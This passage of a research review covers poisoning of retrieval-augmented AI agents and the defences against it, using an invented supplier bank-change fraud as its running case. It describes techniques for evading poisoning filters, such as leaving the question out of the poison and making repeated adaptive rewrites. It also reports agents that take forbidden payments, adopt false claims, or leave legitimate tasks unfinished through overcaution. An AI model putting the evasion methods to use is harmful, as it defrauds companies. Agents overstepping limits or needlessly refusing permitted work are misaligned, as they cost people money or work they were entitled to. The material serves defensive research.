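Qian's attacker needs a copy of a retriever, but not necessarily the one the target uses. Documents written for one retriever reached the top ten results on 57 to 73% of questions when tested on five others. The tests used old language models such as Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, and newer ones might reject more of the false claims. Combining reranking, keyword search and voting among answers from separate documents reduced the attack's success rate from 57.5% to 21.3%, but took eleven times as long.

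*CamoDocs* starts from the same weakness the audit found. The researchers built a simple filter that removes any document containing a near copy of the question. Three older attacks, including PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, succeeded on less than 12% of questions against this filter. The paper's new attack leaves the question out and mixes false content with accurate material on the subject. With Llama-3.1-8B on HotpotQA, it succeeded on 75.2% of questions despite the filter. When the researchers put the question back into the same documents, the success rate fell to 7.8%.

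The older attacks mostly failed even when they paraphrased the question. When the researchers replaced the simple filter with a language model that looks for the question or a close paraphrase, the three attacks succeeded on only 6 to 8% of questions.

On Natural Questions and MS MARCO, however, the new attack's average success rate across seven defences was lower than PoisonedRAG's for all three open-weight models tested. It does work on fairly recent commercial models, averaging 61.8% on HotpotQA for GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. With TrustRAG as the defence, the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 8.3%. These are attack success rates, which don't show directly how many documents each filter caught, because a poisoned document that a filter missed may not affect the model's answer.

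CamoDocs's documents don't read very naturally. Their average perplexity is about 400, and one passage about a musician contains the phrase "PowerShell Syndrome studies". A perplexity filter would probably catch many of them. Qian's documents avoid the high perplexity but contain optimised words that GMTP might find, though neither study tested GMTP.

Both attacks start from a known question, but the attack in *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) does not. The attacker plants a single document without knowing what users will ask, which retriever or language model the system uses, or what else is in the corpus. A model simulates the questions that different types of user might ask, and the attacker writes the document to suit them. The researchers report that, on collections of long, specialised documents, this attack was more effective and harder to notice than earlier ones. A filter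 that looks for the user's exact words would find little to match. The Harrow fraudster is in a similar position but has an easier job, because anyone can guess that a customer will look up where to pay.

### Attackers who know the filter

None of this involves an attacker who studies a particular filter and writes poison to pass it. Few of the filters' developers tested thoroughly against such an attacker. According to Kumar and Sahaym, RAGuard's original evaluation included two adaptive attacks, and it tested paraphrasing the question but not removing it. Kim, Lee and Koo left stronger adaptive attackers out of their evaluation of RAGDefender.

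Kumar and Sahaym ran an adaptive attack on their own scorer. The attacker could submit a document, learn whether it had passed, change some words and try again, up to 500 times per document. In the end, 97.7% of the poisoned documents that the retriever returned got past the scorer. The researchers then ran other filters on the same documents, without adjusting the documents to those filters:

| Filter | Miss rate before / after | False-positive rate before / after |
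|---|---|---|
| RAGuard | 16.2% / 89.7% | 11.9% / 11.5% |
| RAGDefender | 0% / 36.8% | 4.0% / 23.9% |
| TrustRAG, first stage | 0% / 6.9% | 19.8% / 48.7% |

TrustRAG still removed most of the poisoned documents, but it also removed nearly half of the clean ones. An attacker who targeted one of these filters directly would probably do better than the table shows.

The "before" figures are puzzling. The researchers say the original passages did not contain the question, but RAGuard missed only 16.2% of them, compared with 76.3% of passages without the question in the main test. If the original passages did contain the question, deleting it caused much of the increase in RAGuard's miss rate, and the 500 attempts added less than they appear to in the table. The 89.7% miss rate would still be the relevant one for a company facing this attacker.

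Rewriting the documents reduced the share that the retriever returned from 99% to 87%. The attacker also needs some way to learn whether each attempt has passed. A fraudster who can only send letters to a shared mailbox would not normally find out, but an employee with access to the agent could see which documents it used.

### How many alarms would be real

Even if a filter's published error rates are accurate, most of its alarms can be false. Take a detector that catches 98% of poisoned retrievals and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, which is about what RevPRAG achieved in its original tests. Suppose one query in 10,000 returns a poisoned document. In a million queries, 100 are poisoned and the detector catches 98 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 clean ones, which is 9,999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is:

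98 / (98 + 9,999) ≈ 0.97%

If one query in 10,000 is poisoned, staff would have to investigate about 103 alarms to find one attack. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from about 1% to about 0.01%. The one-in-10,000 figure is an assumption, since nobody has published a reliable count of poisoned queries in ordinary business use.

An agent makes this worse because it may run many searches in one task. If it makes 100 checks on clean material, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is:

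1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

If every alarm stops the agent, it will need help to finish most long tasks. Keeping the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 100 checks would require a false-positive rate of about 0.05%. This figure assumes the checks are independent, but in practice the agent may retrieve the same remittance letter in several searches, and a filter that flags it once will flag it every time. Some tasks would then produce many false alarms and others none.

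The numbers improve if the company runs the detector only where fraud is more common. Suppose it checks only letters that announce a change of bank, and one in 50 of these is forged. The table shows the results for three pairs of error rates. The first pair is from the hypothetical detector above, and the other two are from RAGuard's results on Natural Questions in Kumar and Sahaym's audit.

| Detector | Share of flagged letters that are forged | Share of passed letters that are forged |
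|---|---|---|
| 98% caught, 1% false positives | 67% | 0.04% |
| RAGuard, question in the poison | 20% | 0.4% |
| RAGuard, question deleted | 7% | 1.6% |

With the first detector, an alarm would be a good reason to hold a payment, and a letter that passed would be fairly safe. In the last row, 1.6% of the letters that pass are forged, compared with 2% of all letters, so passing barely lowers the chance that a letter is forged. RAGuard's rates come from encyclopaedia passages and could be better or worse for business letters. To find out, the company would have to test the filter on its own correspondence and on forgeries written to resemble it.

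## What can an agent verify for itself before acting?

Most filters look for traces of how someone made a document, and a plain forgery like the Harrow notice may leave none. Before paying, the agent could instead check the claim by looking for evidence, other than the notice, of who owns the new account. Whether this works depends on what evidence the agent can reach.

### One false write-up in a security agent's library

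*Poisoned Playbooks* studied this question with agents that look for weaknesses in software. These agents search a library of 8,651 write-ups of how people tackled similar problems, and use the results to plan their next steps. For each test, the researchers wrote one false write-up, which took 30 to 60 minutes. It might claim that a built-in protection makes a real vulnerability harmless. They counted the claim as adopted if the agent's plan depended on something found only in the false write-up.

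The researchers tested agents on 11 practice challenges (deliberately vulnerable programs) and 11 real vulnerabilities. They used two generations of Claude, Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, and repeated some of the challenges with GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. In some runs they gave the agent the false write-up along with the program's code, and in others the agent had to find the write-up through its own search.

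Opus 4.6 always rejected the false claims about the three well-documented real vulnerabilities. Another eight became public after the model's training, and it adopted the false claims about seven of them, with a reported adoption rate of 100% for each. It rejected the eighth claim, about the database Redis, citing specific knowledge of how Redis isolates the scripts it runs. An earlier model had adopted that claim.

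### Three levels of verifiability

The researchers explain this pattern by what the agent can use to refute a claim. Let c be the claim, S the material the agent has at hand, such as source code, and K the model's parametric knowledge. The level of the claim is:

level(c; S, K) = 1, if S is enough to confirm or refute c

level(c; S, K) = 2, if S is not enough, but K is enough to judge whether c is plausible

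level(c; S, K) = 3, otherwise

A claim about what a program's own code does is level 1 if the agent has the code. A claim about a famous vulnerability is level 2, because the model's training data covered it. Level 3 includes claims about how an outside component behaves when it runs, if the agent has neither its code nor reliable knowledge of it. According to the study, agents reject level 1 claims once they examine the evidence, differ on level 2 claims, and consistently adopt level 3 claims.

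Newer models are trained on more information, so some claims move from level 3 to level 2, as the Redis claim did. But a newer model still can't read code it hasn't been given.

Tools can also change a claim's level. None of the agents tried to look up the exact version of a component or run it to see what it did. Doing either would have added to S and might have settled some of the level 3 claims.

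### What the study predicts and what it only describes

The 100% figure for level 3 is partly a result of how the researchers assigned the levels. For the real vulnerabilities, they considered both the type of evidence available and whether the model adopted the claim. If Opus 4.6 had rejected one of the seven, they could have moved it to level 2, as they did with Redis. The seven are also newer than the three well-documented cases, and the researchers deliberately chose false claims for them that the published description of the vulnerability could not settle.

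One practice challenge shows how uncertain the levels are. Its false claim was about how a database behaves. All three model families adopted the claim when nothing competed with the false write-up. In a full run with tools, the agent rejected the claim after finding code that contradicted it, which would put the claim at level 1. Yet the researchers list it among the level 3 cases when they test a remedy.

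They also withheld correct write-ups in some runs, so that the false one was the only source on the point. In those runs, Claude adopted the false claim in five of five challenges, and GPT-5.3 and Gemini in nine of nine. Because the agents had only one source, these figures are weak evidence of how often agents would adopt false claims from an ordinary library. The researchers report that adoption fell with moderate competition from other evidence and reached zero when the competing evidence was strong. They don't give rates for the middle of that range or the number of runs behind each percentage.

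The idea can be tested. Someone who has not seen the results could list what the agent has at hand and use that list to assign claims to level 1. To identify level 2 claims, they could ask the model about each claim before it reads any documents. The remaining claims would be at level 3. If the idea is right, the agent will adopt the level 3 claims and reject the level 1 claims.

Zhao and Lin's controlled follow-up tests part of this better because it kept the request the same and changed only the records that determined whether the task was permitted. The six models completed the task in 89.5% of runs when the records permitted it, and usually held back when the records forbade it or were missing. So agents do respond to evidence they can look up. The security agents probably adopted their level 3 claims because a false document supplied the evidence they were missing.

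### Asking the agent to separate what it has verified

The first remedy in *Poisoned Playbooks* is to tell the agent to sort claims into those it can verify from the material at hand and those it can't. On five practice challenges that the researchers place at level 3, this cut adoption of the false claim from 100% to zero or nearly zero. The agent labelled the claim as unverified and went back to a plan based on the source code.

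This instruction is more specific than a general warning to be careful, which made Llama-3-8B repeat more false answers in Dahal and Xiong's tests. It also worked because the agent had something reliable to fall back on, but it produces no new evidence. If the Harrow agent labels the new account as unverified, it falls back on the account in the contract, which Harrow may really have closed. The agent would avoid paying a fraudster but still wouldn't know where to send the money.

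Agents can also misuse accurate documents. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) gave search agents accurate evidence about a question close to the one asked, and found that they sometimes answered that question instead. Telling the agents to check the evidence against the exact terms of the question made this error less common but didn't eliminate it. The Harrow agent might make the same mistake with a genuine letter that lists the account of Harrow's Canadian branch.

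### Comparing several sources

The second remedy is to retrieve several documents and compare them. *Poisoned Playbooks* reports, without giving figures, that this substantially reduced adoption when correct documents were available. When none were available, a wider search returned only more weak evidence.

Even when correct sources are available, an agent may not use them. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, built four fictional webs with 15,476 articles in total and asked questions that models could answer only by searching. They then placed one false article at the top of the first search results and kept all the true ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. It averaged 6.61 tool calls per question with the false article and 6.45 without it, although it could have made far more. People using the same search tool answered 98% of questions correctly without the false article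 and 93% with it, though this was a small sample from one of the four webs.

GPT-5 was the newest of the six models in that test, and later models may do better. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten more recent agents with planted pages that promoted fictional brands. One version of the pages simply praised the brand, another worked the praise into an ordinary guide or review, and a third backed it with invented ratings, certificates and test reports. With normal instructions, the agents looked up the brand and read new, independent evidence in only about 2% of the runs in which they had seen planted text. A prompt warning them about poisoning raised this to 17%.

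The prompt reduced bad recommendations, but how much depended on the model. On the pages with invented evidence, the share of answers recommending the fictional brand fell from 52% to 33% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 36% to 19% for Kimi-K3, but only from 47% to 43% for GPT-5.6-sol. With the prompt, the rate across all ten agents was 29% for plain praise, 36% for the guides and reviews, and 39% for the pages with invented evidence. The agents checked equally often in all three versions, so less checking does not explain the higher rates for better-supported brands.

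No page contradicts a claim about a brand that does not exist, as with the fictional restaurant near Austin, so the agent has to notice that independent sources never mention the brand. Bi and colleagues describe a televised investigation from March 2026 that exploited this lack of contradiction. Its makers invented a fitness tracker called Apollo-9 and published fake reviews, rankings and testimonials for it. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations.

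Checking a claim against several sources helps only if the sources are independent. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tests a case in which a review cites an apparently authoritative page and a forum post cites both, so all three results have one origin. Searching the same corpus again has the same weakness, because planted documents can steer the next search, as in the attack by Choi and colleagues.

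### Which check would settle Harrow's bank details

The notice makes several claims, and the agent can check some of them:

| Claim in the notice | What the agent can check it against | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow's old account is the one the company has been paying | The contract and the two old letters | 1 |
| The new bank exists | The model's own knowledge | 2 |
| Harrow owns the new account | Nothing in the corpus or in the model | 3 |

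A forger who has seen one old invoice can get the first two claims right, so checking them catches only careless forgeries. Whether to pay depends on the third claim, which the agent can't verify by rereading or by using a better model.

A phone call to Harrow would settle the claim, as long as the number comes from the contract or the supplier register, because whoever wrote the notice probably doesn't control Harrow's phone line. A number printed on the notice may be the fraudster's. Once staff record the result where outsiders can't write, the claim moves to level 1, and the agent can look it up before this payment and every later one.

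Zhao and Lin build this rule into their benchmark. In its payment-fraud tasks, the agent must establish that someone confirmed the payee's bank details through the contact channel on file, and changing those details without a call-back counts as harm. Someone must also answer the call. In SJ Computers v. Travelers, a 2021 case among the 37 real incidents they collected, nobody answered the call-back and the payment went ahead anyway.

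Some of the tasks closely resemble the Harrow case. All the evidence comes from the person making the request, such as a phone number in a letter, a screenshot or a forwarded email, and the company's own records don't confirm it. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol each took a forbidden action in five of 24 such runs and in none of their other 537 suspicious runs, so only this kind of evidence misled them. The rate is rough, because each model's five failures came from just two task variants and only some of these tasks involve payments. Gemini 4 took no forbidden action in its 24 runs, but it left 17% of the matching legitimate tasks unfinished.

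An attacker can also interfere with a check the agent can make. In the invoice task from *SkillSafetyBench*, the attacker plants a note that explains away account mismatches and alters the agent's workflow instructions so that consulting the note looks like normal procedure. To prevent this, the company has to keep its rules for checking payments where retrieved text can't change them.

### Looking for evidence against the payment

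An agent that looks for evidence supporting its planned action will often find some, even when that action is wrong. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent splitting a dinner bill. The agent confirms the total and the guest list, but misses a message in which one guest cancelled. The paper's method, BlackSwan, makes the agent look for evidence against its planned action.

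Before any action that would change something, the agent predicts what the action should achieve. Then, before gathering new evidence, it lists specific ways the action could be wrong. It tests each suspicion using what it has already seen or read-only lookups. If it confirms one, it withholds the action and drafts another.

The researchers tested this on 417 difficult tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. Qwen3.5-27B completed 58% of them without any checks and 85% with BlackSwan. ACCORD, a method that looks for evidence in favour of an action, reached 64% in the researchers' reconstruction and 70% in its original paper. Writing the suspicions down first was important. In a separate comparison with the model's reasoning mode off, looking for problems beat looking for support by 5.6 percentage points when the agent had to list its questions in advance, but by only 0.1 points when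 it didn't have to.

None of these tests included anything planted by an attacker. One rule of the method would also be dangerous for the Harrow payment. If the agent can neither confirm nor dismiss a suspicion, it can mark it as "deferred", and deferred suspicions do not stop the action. This is sensible for a possible network failure, which the agent can't rule out in advance. But the suspicion that the notice is forged would probably be deferred too, and the agent would pay. For payments, the company would need a rule that an unresolved suspicion about the account blocks the transfer.

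### What checking costs

On three of four models, BlackSwan completed 1.4 to 2.3 times as many tasks as an agent without checks, but used 1.5 to 9.4 times as much computation. The warning prompt that Bi and colleagues tested required less extra computation, adding an average of 1.8 tool calls per question and about 25% more text for the model to process. It also slightly lowered the usefulness scores that a judge model gave each of the ten agents' answers.

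Checking everything can stop an agent from doing much of its work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, studied agents that act on stored facts which may have gone out of date. They compared three policies on 100 AppWorld tasks, running each task once with accurate memories and once with stale ones:

| Policy | Harmful actions allowed | Tasks completed | Average cost of checks, in the study's units |
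|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Always check | 6% | 11% | 5.6 |
| Check when it could change the decision | 8% | 28% | 2.1 |

The agent that always checked carried out only 55% of the safe actions. The selective policy prevented nearly as much harm and completed more than twice as many tasks, though the sample is small and the margins of error are wide.

The selective policy weighs the cost of a check against the harm it could prevent. Suppose, as before, that 2% of bank-change notices are forged, and that holding the Harrow payment costs $200 in late fees and staff time, and a call costs $20 and gives the right answer 99% of the time. Paying without a check has an expected loss of 0.02 × $48,000 = $960, so even holding the payment is better. If p is the chance of forgery before the call and r is the reliability of the call, the chance of forgery after Harrow confirms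 the account is:

p⁺ = p(1 − r) / [(1 − p)r + p(1 − r)] = 0.0002 / 0.9704 ≈ 0.02%

The expected loss from paying is then about $10. Calling first costs about $36 on average, including the call and the cost of holding the payment when the answer is no. For a $50 invoice, the expected loss from paying at once is $1, so a $20 call isn't worth making.

Suppose the agent searches the corpus again instead of calling, and the search gives the right answer only 60% of the time. After a confirming result, the chance of forgery is still 1.3%, and the expected loss from paying is about $644. The company should hold the payment whatever the search returns, so the search has no value. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that for any imperfect check, there is a level of potential harm above which even a confirming result does not justify the action.

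Recent models differ in how much legitimate work they leave unfinished because they are careful. In Zhao and Lin's main test, GPT-6 Astra avoided forbidden actions in 99.1% of suspicious runs but left 15.8% of legitimate tasks unfinished. For Gemini 4, the figures were 98.2% and 5.8%. Runs took about a minute on average and involved eight to eleven tool calls, so looking things up in the company's systems is quick. Waiting for a person takes longer, but the test does not measure that wait. The researchers excluded 174 runs of legitimate tasks in which an agent asked the user to verify something and they had prepared no reply. Counting these runs as unfinished would lower GPT-6 Astra's completion rate from 84% to 80%.

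## How should an agent act when no check settles the matter?

Suppose nobody at Harrow answers the phone, a detector puts the chance of forgery at a few per cent, and the invoice is due today. The agent can pay the new account, pay the old one or hold the payment, and any of these could be wrong. The best choice depends on what each mistake would cost.

### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that a document is poisoned, M the cost of relying on a poisoned document, and B the cost of blocking a clean one. Relying on the document has an expected cost of p × M, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when:

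p × M > (1 − p) × B

p > B / (M + B) = 1 / (1 + r), where r = M / B

Kumar and Sahaym apply this rule, a standard result from 2001, in their October 2026 audit. If both mistakes are equally harmful, r is 1, and the agent should block a document that is more likely than not to be poisoned. If missing a poisoned document is 20 times as harmful as blocking a clean one, r is 20, and the agent should block any document whose probability of being poisoned is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

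The table applies the rule to three things the accounts agent might do with the Harrow notice. The costs are illustrative.

| Action | Cost if the notice is forged | Cost of wrongly blocking | r | Block above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the account to a list of proposed changes, which staff can undo | $20 | $20 | 1 | 50% |
| Pay a $4,000 invoice by irreversible transfer | $4,000 | $200 | 20 | 4.8% |
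| Pay the $48,000 invoice by irreversible transfer | $48,000 | $200 | 240 | 0.4% |

If the chance that the notice is forged is 10%, the agent should propose the change of account but make neither payment. If it is 2%, the agent should pay the $4,000 invoice and hold the $48,000 one. The same notice can therefore be reliable enough for one action and not for another.

For a payment, "block" should mean holding the money. If a filter only removed the notice, the agent would pay the old account instead, which could also be wrong.

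Kumar and Sahaym attach the cost ratio to the type of task, so nothing in a document, such as a forger's "routine" label on a letter, can change the threshold. None of the defences they surveyed sets its threshold according to the harm a mistake would do. Most use a percentile of the scores of clean documents, or a fixed number.

### Why the probabilities must be accurate

The rule needs a calibrated p, meaning that about 10% of the documents with a score of 10% are poisoned. Many detectors produce scores that are not probabilities. Even a calibrated score becomes inaccurate when poison is rarer than it was in the calibration data.

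Kumar and Sahaym calibrated their scorer on retrieved documents of which 34% were poisoned. Suppose a company used it on bank-change notices, of which 2% are forged. The odds of forgery would start about 25 times lower than the odds of poisoning in the calibration data, so a score of 50% would correspond to a real probability of about 4%. An agent that used the scores without correcting for this would hold many $4,000 payments that it should make.

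The error can also go in the more dangerous direction, letting poison through. In the audit's test with padded medical passages, the scorer's probabilities were off by an average of 47 percentage points, and the cost-based threshold missed as much poison as the fixed threshold of 50%.

The audit also compared the fixed threshold with the cost-based one and with a version that accounts for the source's record. In 12 of 26 combinations of corpus and attack, all three produced the same decision on every document. Five of these matches were inevitable because r was 1. Kumar and Sahaym attribute the other seven to giveaways in the poisoned text, which pushed the scores so close to 0 or 1 that no document fell between the thresholds. So a test on easily detected poison can't show whether a company has chosen its threshold well.

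The choice of threshold mattered where the scores were more spread out. On legal contracts, with the length cue removed, the cost-based threshold cut expected harm per 1,000 queries from 4,195 to 2,585 in the audit's units.

### Asking a person

The agent can also pass the decision to a person, at a cost A. If that person always finds the right answer, asking is the cheapest option when A is less than both p × M and (1 − p) × B, which means:

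A / M < p < 1 − A / B

If a review costs $20, the agent should request one for the $48,000 payment whenever the chance of forgery is between 0.04% and 90%. For the $4,000 payment, the range is 0.5% to 90%. For the list of proposed changes, a review costs as much as either mistake, so it is never worthwhile. Kumar and Sahaym include the option to request a review in their rule but did not test it in their main experiments.

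The total cost depends on how often the agent asks for review. The hypothetical detector with a 1% false-positive rate produced about 10,100 alarms in a million queries, of which 98 were real. At $20 each, reviewing them all would cost about $202,000, or roughly $2,060 per attack found. That is worth paying if each attack would have taken $48,000, but not if most would only have corrupted a chatbot's answer. Reviewers who see about 100 false alarms for every real one may also start approving requests out of habit.

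Asking only about consequential actions is much cheaper than asking about every action. A company that receives 500 notices of changed bank details a year could review every one for $10,000, without a detector.

The reviewer also needs evidence that the agent doesn't have. If the agent sends only a summary of the notice and an "approve" button, the reviewer is judging the same forgery with less time to read it. Replying to the email doesn't help if the fraudster controls the mailbox. The request should include the exact amount, the account, the document the account came from, and a contact channel that the company already had on file.

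### Answering from each document separately

Some safeguards limit the effect of a poisoned document without having to recognise it. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, in which the model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the system then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer based on it but can't affect how the model reads the others.

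The simplest way to combine the answers is a vote. Suppose a search for Harrow's account returns seven passages, two of them forged. Of the five genuine passages, four give the old account and one gives the account of Harrow's Canadian branch, so the old account leads by three votes. Even if both forged passages give the Canadian account, the old account still wins four to three. Adding a third forged passage could tie the vote at four each, so the old account would no longer be guaranteed to win.

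In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the genuine votes is larger than the number of forged passages. This is true whatever the forged passages say and however much the attacker knows about the defence. But the company can't tell which votes are genuine, so it has to assume an upper limit on the number of forged passages.

A plain vote doesn't work when answers can differ in wording, so RobustRAG can count keywords instead. It counts each keyword once per answer, drops the rare ones, and asks the model to answer the question from the remaining keywords alone. With the default settings for short answers, if ten passages each produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers to be kept. The account number from a single forged notice would not reach the model, but a number shared by two forgeries would, alongside the genuine one.

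Xiang and colleagues measured how often they could guarantee a correct answer when one of ten passages was malicious. On short-answer questions about the news, with Mistral-7B, the keyword method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. It guaranteed a correct answer on 38%, while ordinary RAG guaranteed none. On multiple-choice questions, which allow a plain vote, they could guarantee a correct answer on 71%.

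RobustRAG did better than its guarantee against the two attacks the researchers ran. PoisonedRAG's success rate on the short-answer questions fell from 80% to 15%, and the share of correct answers under attack rose from 16% to 72%. RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times, because the model processes only one passage per call. All the models were small or old, and each test used at most 100 questions.

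The guarantee weakens as the number of malicious passages grows, and disappears when they make up half the set. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer reliably from the passages alone if the malicious ones outnumbered the useful ones. They don't use dates or search rankings to settle such cases, because an attacker can manipulate both. *PRA-RAG* (2026) also aims for provable robustness by combining results from several small samples of the retrieved texts. Its default test poisons one of eight texts, so it also starts with a clear majority of genuine texts.

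RobustRAG is poorly suited to questions that require several documents, because no single passage contains the answer. This may be why the keyword method had so little effect on HotpotQA in Dahal and Xiong's tests. The system can group neighbouring passages and answer from each group, which in one test removed a seven-point loss of accuracy. But one forged passage then corrupts its whole group's answer, which weakens the guarantee.

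For the Harrow payment, voting has the same weakness as the contradiction filter, because the three older documents would outvote a genuine notice just as they would a forged one. An agent that relied on voting would keep paying a closed account until most documents in the corpus gave the new one. Voting works better for facts that rarely change, or for questions that many independent sources have answered recently.

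### What a signature proves

Another way to limit the damage is to accept certain documents only from known senders. Harrow could sign its letters with a secret digital key, and the company could check each signature with the matching public key. The check would fail if a letter came from an outsider or if someone had changed a digit after Harrow signed it.

However, a valid signature proves only that someone with Harrow's key signed those exact words, not that the account number is right. If Harrow's clerk mistypes the number and then signs the letter, the signature is still valid. It is also valid on a letter forged by someone who has stolen the key or taken over the account that signs the letters.

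A company can also keep a record of how reliable each sender has been. In Kumar and Sahaym's rule, this record multiplies the odds of poisoning by a factor κ, which changes the threshold to:

1 / (1 + r × κ)

The factor is limited to between 0.25 and 20. When r is 20, the best possible record raises the threshold from 4.8% to 16.7%, and the worst lowers it to 0.25%. Because the factor can't fall below 0.25, no sender can earn complete trust.

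Even so, an attacker could send accurate documents for months and then exploit the good record. In a simulation of this, staff had to confirm 19 poisoned documents before the system treated the sender as neutral again. Under a different assumption about how common poison is, they had to confirm three, which could still be too many for payments. The researchers did not show that these records help to find poison, because in their data the source's identity already revealed which documents were poisoned.

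### Separating instructions from data

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL, a 2025 design that restricts what retrieved text can make an agent do. One language model writes a plan from the user's request without seeing any retrieved text. A second model reads the untrusted documents but can't use any tools. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks that data against security rules before each tool call. In the AgentDojo test environment, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injection attacks, and the agent performed its tasks about as well as before.

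When an employee asks the Harrow agent to pay the invoice, the planning model might write four steps: find the invoice, read the amount, find Harrow's account number, and send the money. A sentence hidden in the notice telling the agent to email the company's contracts to a stranger would have no effect, because the model that reads it can't send email and the plan has no such step.

Separating instructions from data doesn't stop a forged account number, because the number is data. The plan requires an account number, the reading model extracts the forged one from the notice, and the program puts it into the transfer. Every step is what the employee wanted except that the account number is wrong.

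CaMeL can still stop this payment if someone has written the right rule. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* mentions that the security rules can block an altered recipient address. CaMeL tracks that the account number came from the shared mailbox, so a rule allowing transfers only to accounts from the supplier register would stop the payment. If the supplier had really changed banks, the rule would also stop the payment until someone updated the register. The protection depends on the rule and on how carefully the company maintains the register, so the company still needs to establish who owns the account.

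CaMeL's rules sit outside the model, so it works with models that a company can't retrain or inspect. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares it with sandboxing, which restricts what the agent as a whole can access. If a sandbox permits email, an attacker can still get the agent to send out sensitive data in a plausible message. A rule that checks each message and the origin of its contents can prevent that. The paper also notes a weakness in CaMeL's design, which is that it writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and some features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow.

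### Limits on what the agent may do

A company can get much of this protection from ordinary permissions. The payment agent could be allowed to pay accounts in the supplier register but not to edit the register. The bank could refuse transfers above a set amount unless a member of staff approves them. As long as other systems enforce these limits, the agent can't bypass them, however convincing it finds the notice.

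Limits also change the costs in the decision rule. If the agent can send at most $5,000 to a new account without a person's approval, the most that can be lost to a forged notice is $5,000, and r falls from 240 to 25. The limit has to apply to total payments to the account, or a series of smaller payments could get around it. A 24-hour delay on the first payment to a new account would also help, because staff could cancel the payment in that time at little cost.

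OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, gives similar advice in its 2025 list for applications built on language models. It recommends giving the application only the permissions it needs, asking a person to approve high-risk actions, and having other systems check authorisation rather than the model. NIST's 2025 guide to attacks on AI suggests that designers assume prompt injection can succeed whenever a model reads untrusted text. Much of this advice is about injected instructions, but permission limits also work against false facts. Human approval works against them only if the person checks the account using a source other than the notice.

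### Tracing the cause afterwards

If a forged notice gets past all of this, the company will want to find it before it causes another payment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built RAGForensics to do this. A user first reports a question and the wrong answer to it. The tool then retrieves the five texts that best match the question and uses a language model to judge whether each one encourages that answer. It removes the texts that do and retrieves replacements until it has five that don't.

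The researchers tested it on three attacks and three corpora, with 50 wrong answers for each combination. It classified at least 97.4% of the texts correctly, missed at most 3.2% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. It still detected poisoned text with an added claim that the text would lead to the correct answer.

Much of the same team later built RAGOrigin and found that RAGForensics fails on some attacks that make a system refuse to answer. The poisoned texts in these attacks contain instructions that also mislead the model doing the tracing. In one such attack, Phantom, RAGForensics missed 79% of the poisoned texts on Natural Questions and 87% on HotpotQA.

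RAGOrigin goes down the retriever's ranking in groups of five texts and has the model answer from each group, rather than judge each text. It stops when half of the groups tested so far don't produce the wrong answer. If five planted texts fill the first group, the search ends after two groups, or ten texts. If 15 fill the first three groups, it ends after six groups, or 30 texts.

RAGOrigin then scores each text on how closely its embedding matches the question, how well a small language model can predict the question from the text, and how probable the wrong answer is given the text. It puts the three scores on the same scale, averages them, and uses a clustering algorithm to split the texts into two groups. It labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

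Zhang and colleagues report that, across nine attacks and five corpora, RAGOrigin missed less than 1% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors. After the researchers deleted the texts it identified, almost none of the attacks still worked.

These figures may be too favourable. In Kumar and Sahaym's survey, the tests of both tools used poison that contained the target question. A copied question would raise two of RAGOrigin's three scores, so the tool might perform worse on a notice that never mentions the agent's query. Because the clustering always produces a higher-scoring group, RAGOrigin will always flag something as responsible, even when poison did not cause the error.

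RAGForensics partly addresses that last problem by deleting the texts it has flagged and asking the question again. If the wrong answer remains, the tool rules out poison as the cause. Like the removal test, this method can't distinguish a forged notice from an honest but outdated one.

Tran and colleagues call such tools "largely diagnostic rather than preventive". A two-second delay would be acceptable for a bank transfer, but the tools can't run before the payment because someone must first identify the answer as wrong, and nobody knows that yet. The company might find out three weeks later, when Harrow asks why its invoice is still unpaid.

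By then, tracing can protect the next payment. Staff can use it to find the notice and remove it from the corpus, and to identify the sender and check their other documents. They can also look for earlier payments to the same account. All of this is easier if the agent has logged which documents it read before each action, because the fraudster may have since deleted or replaced the notice. Staff have to search the agent's memory separately, because both tools search only the corpus and a saved note may still contain the account number.
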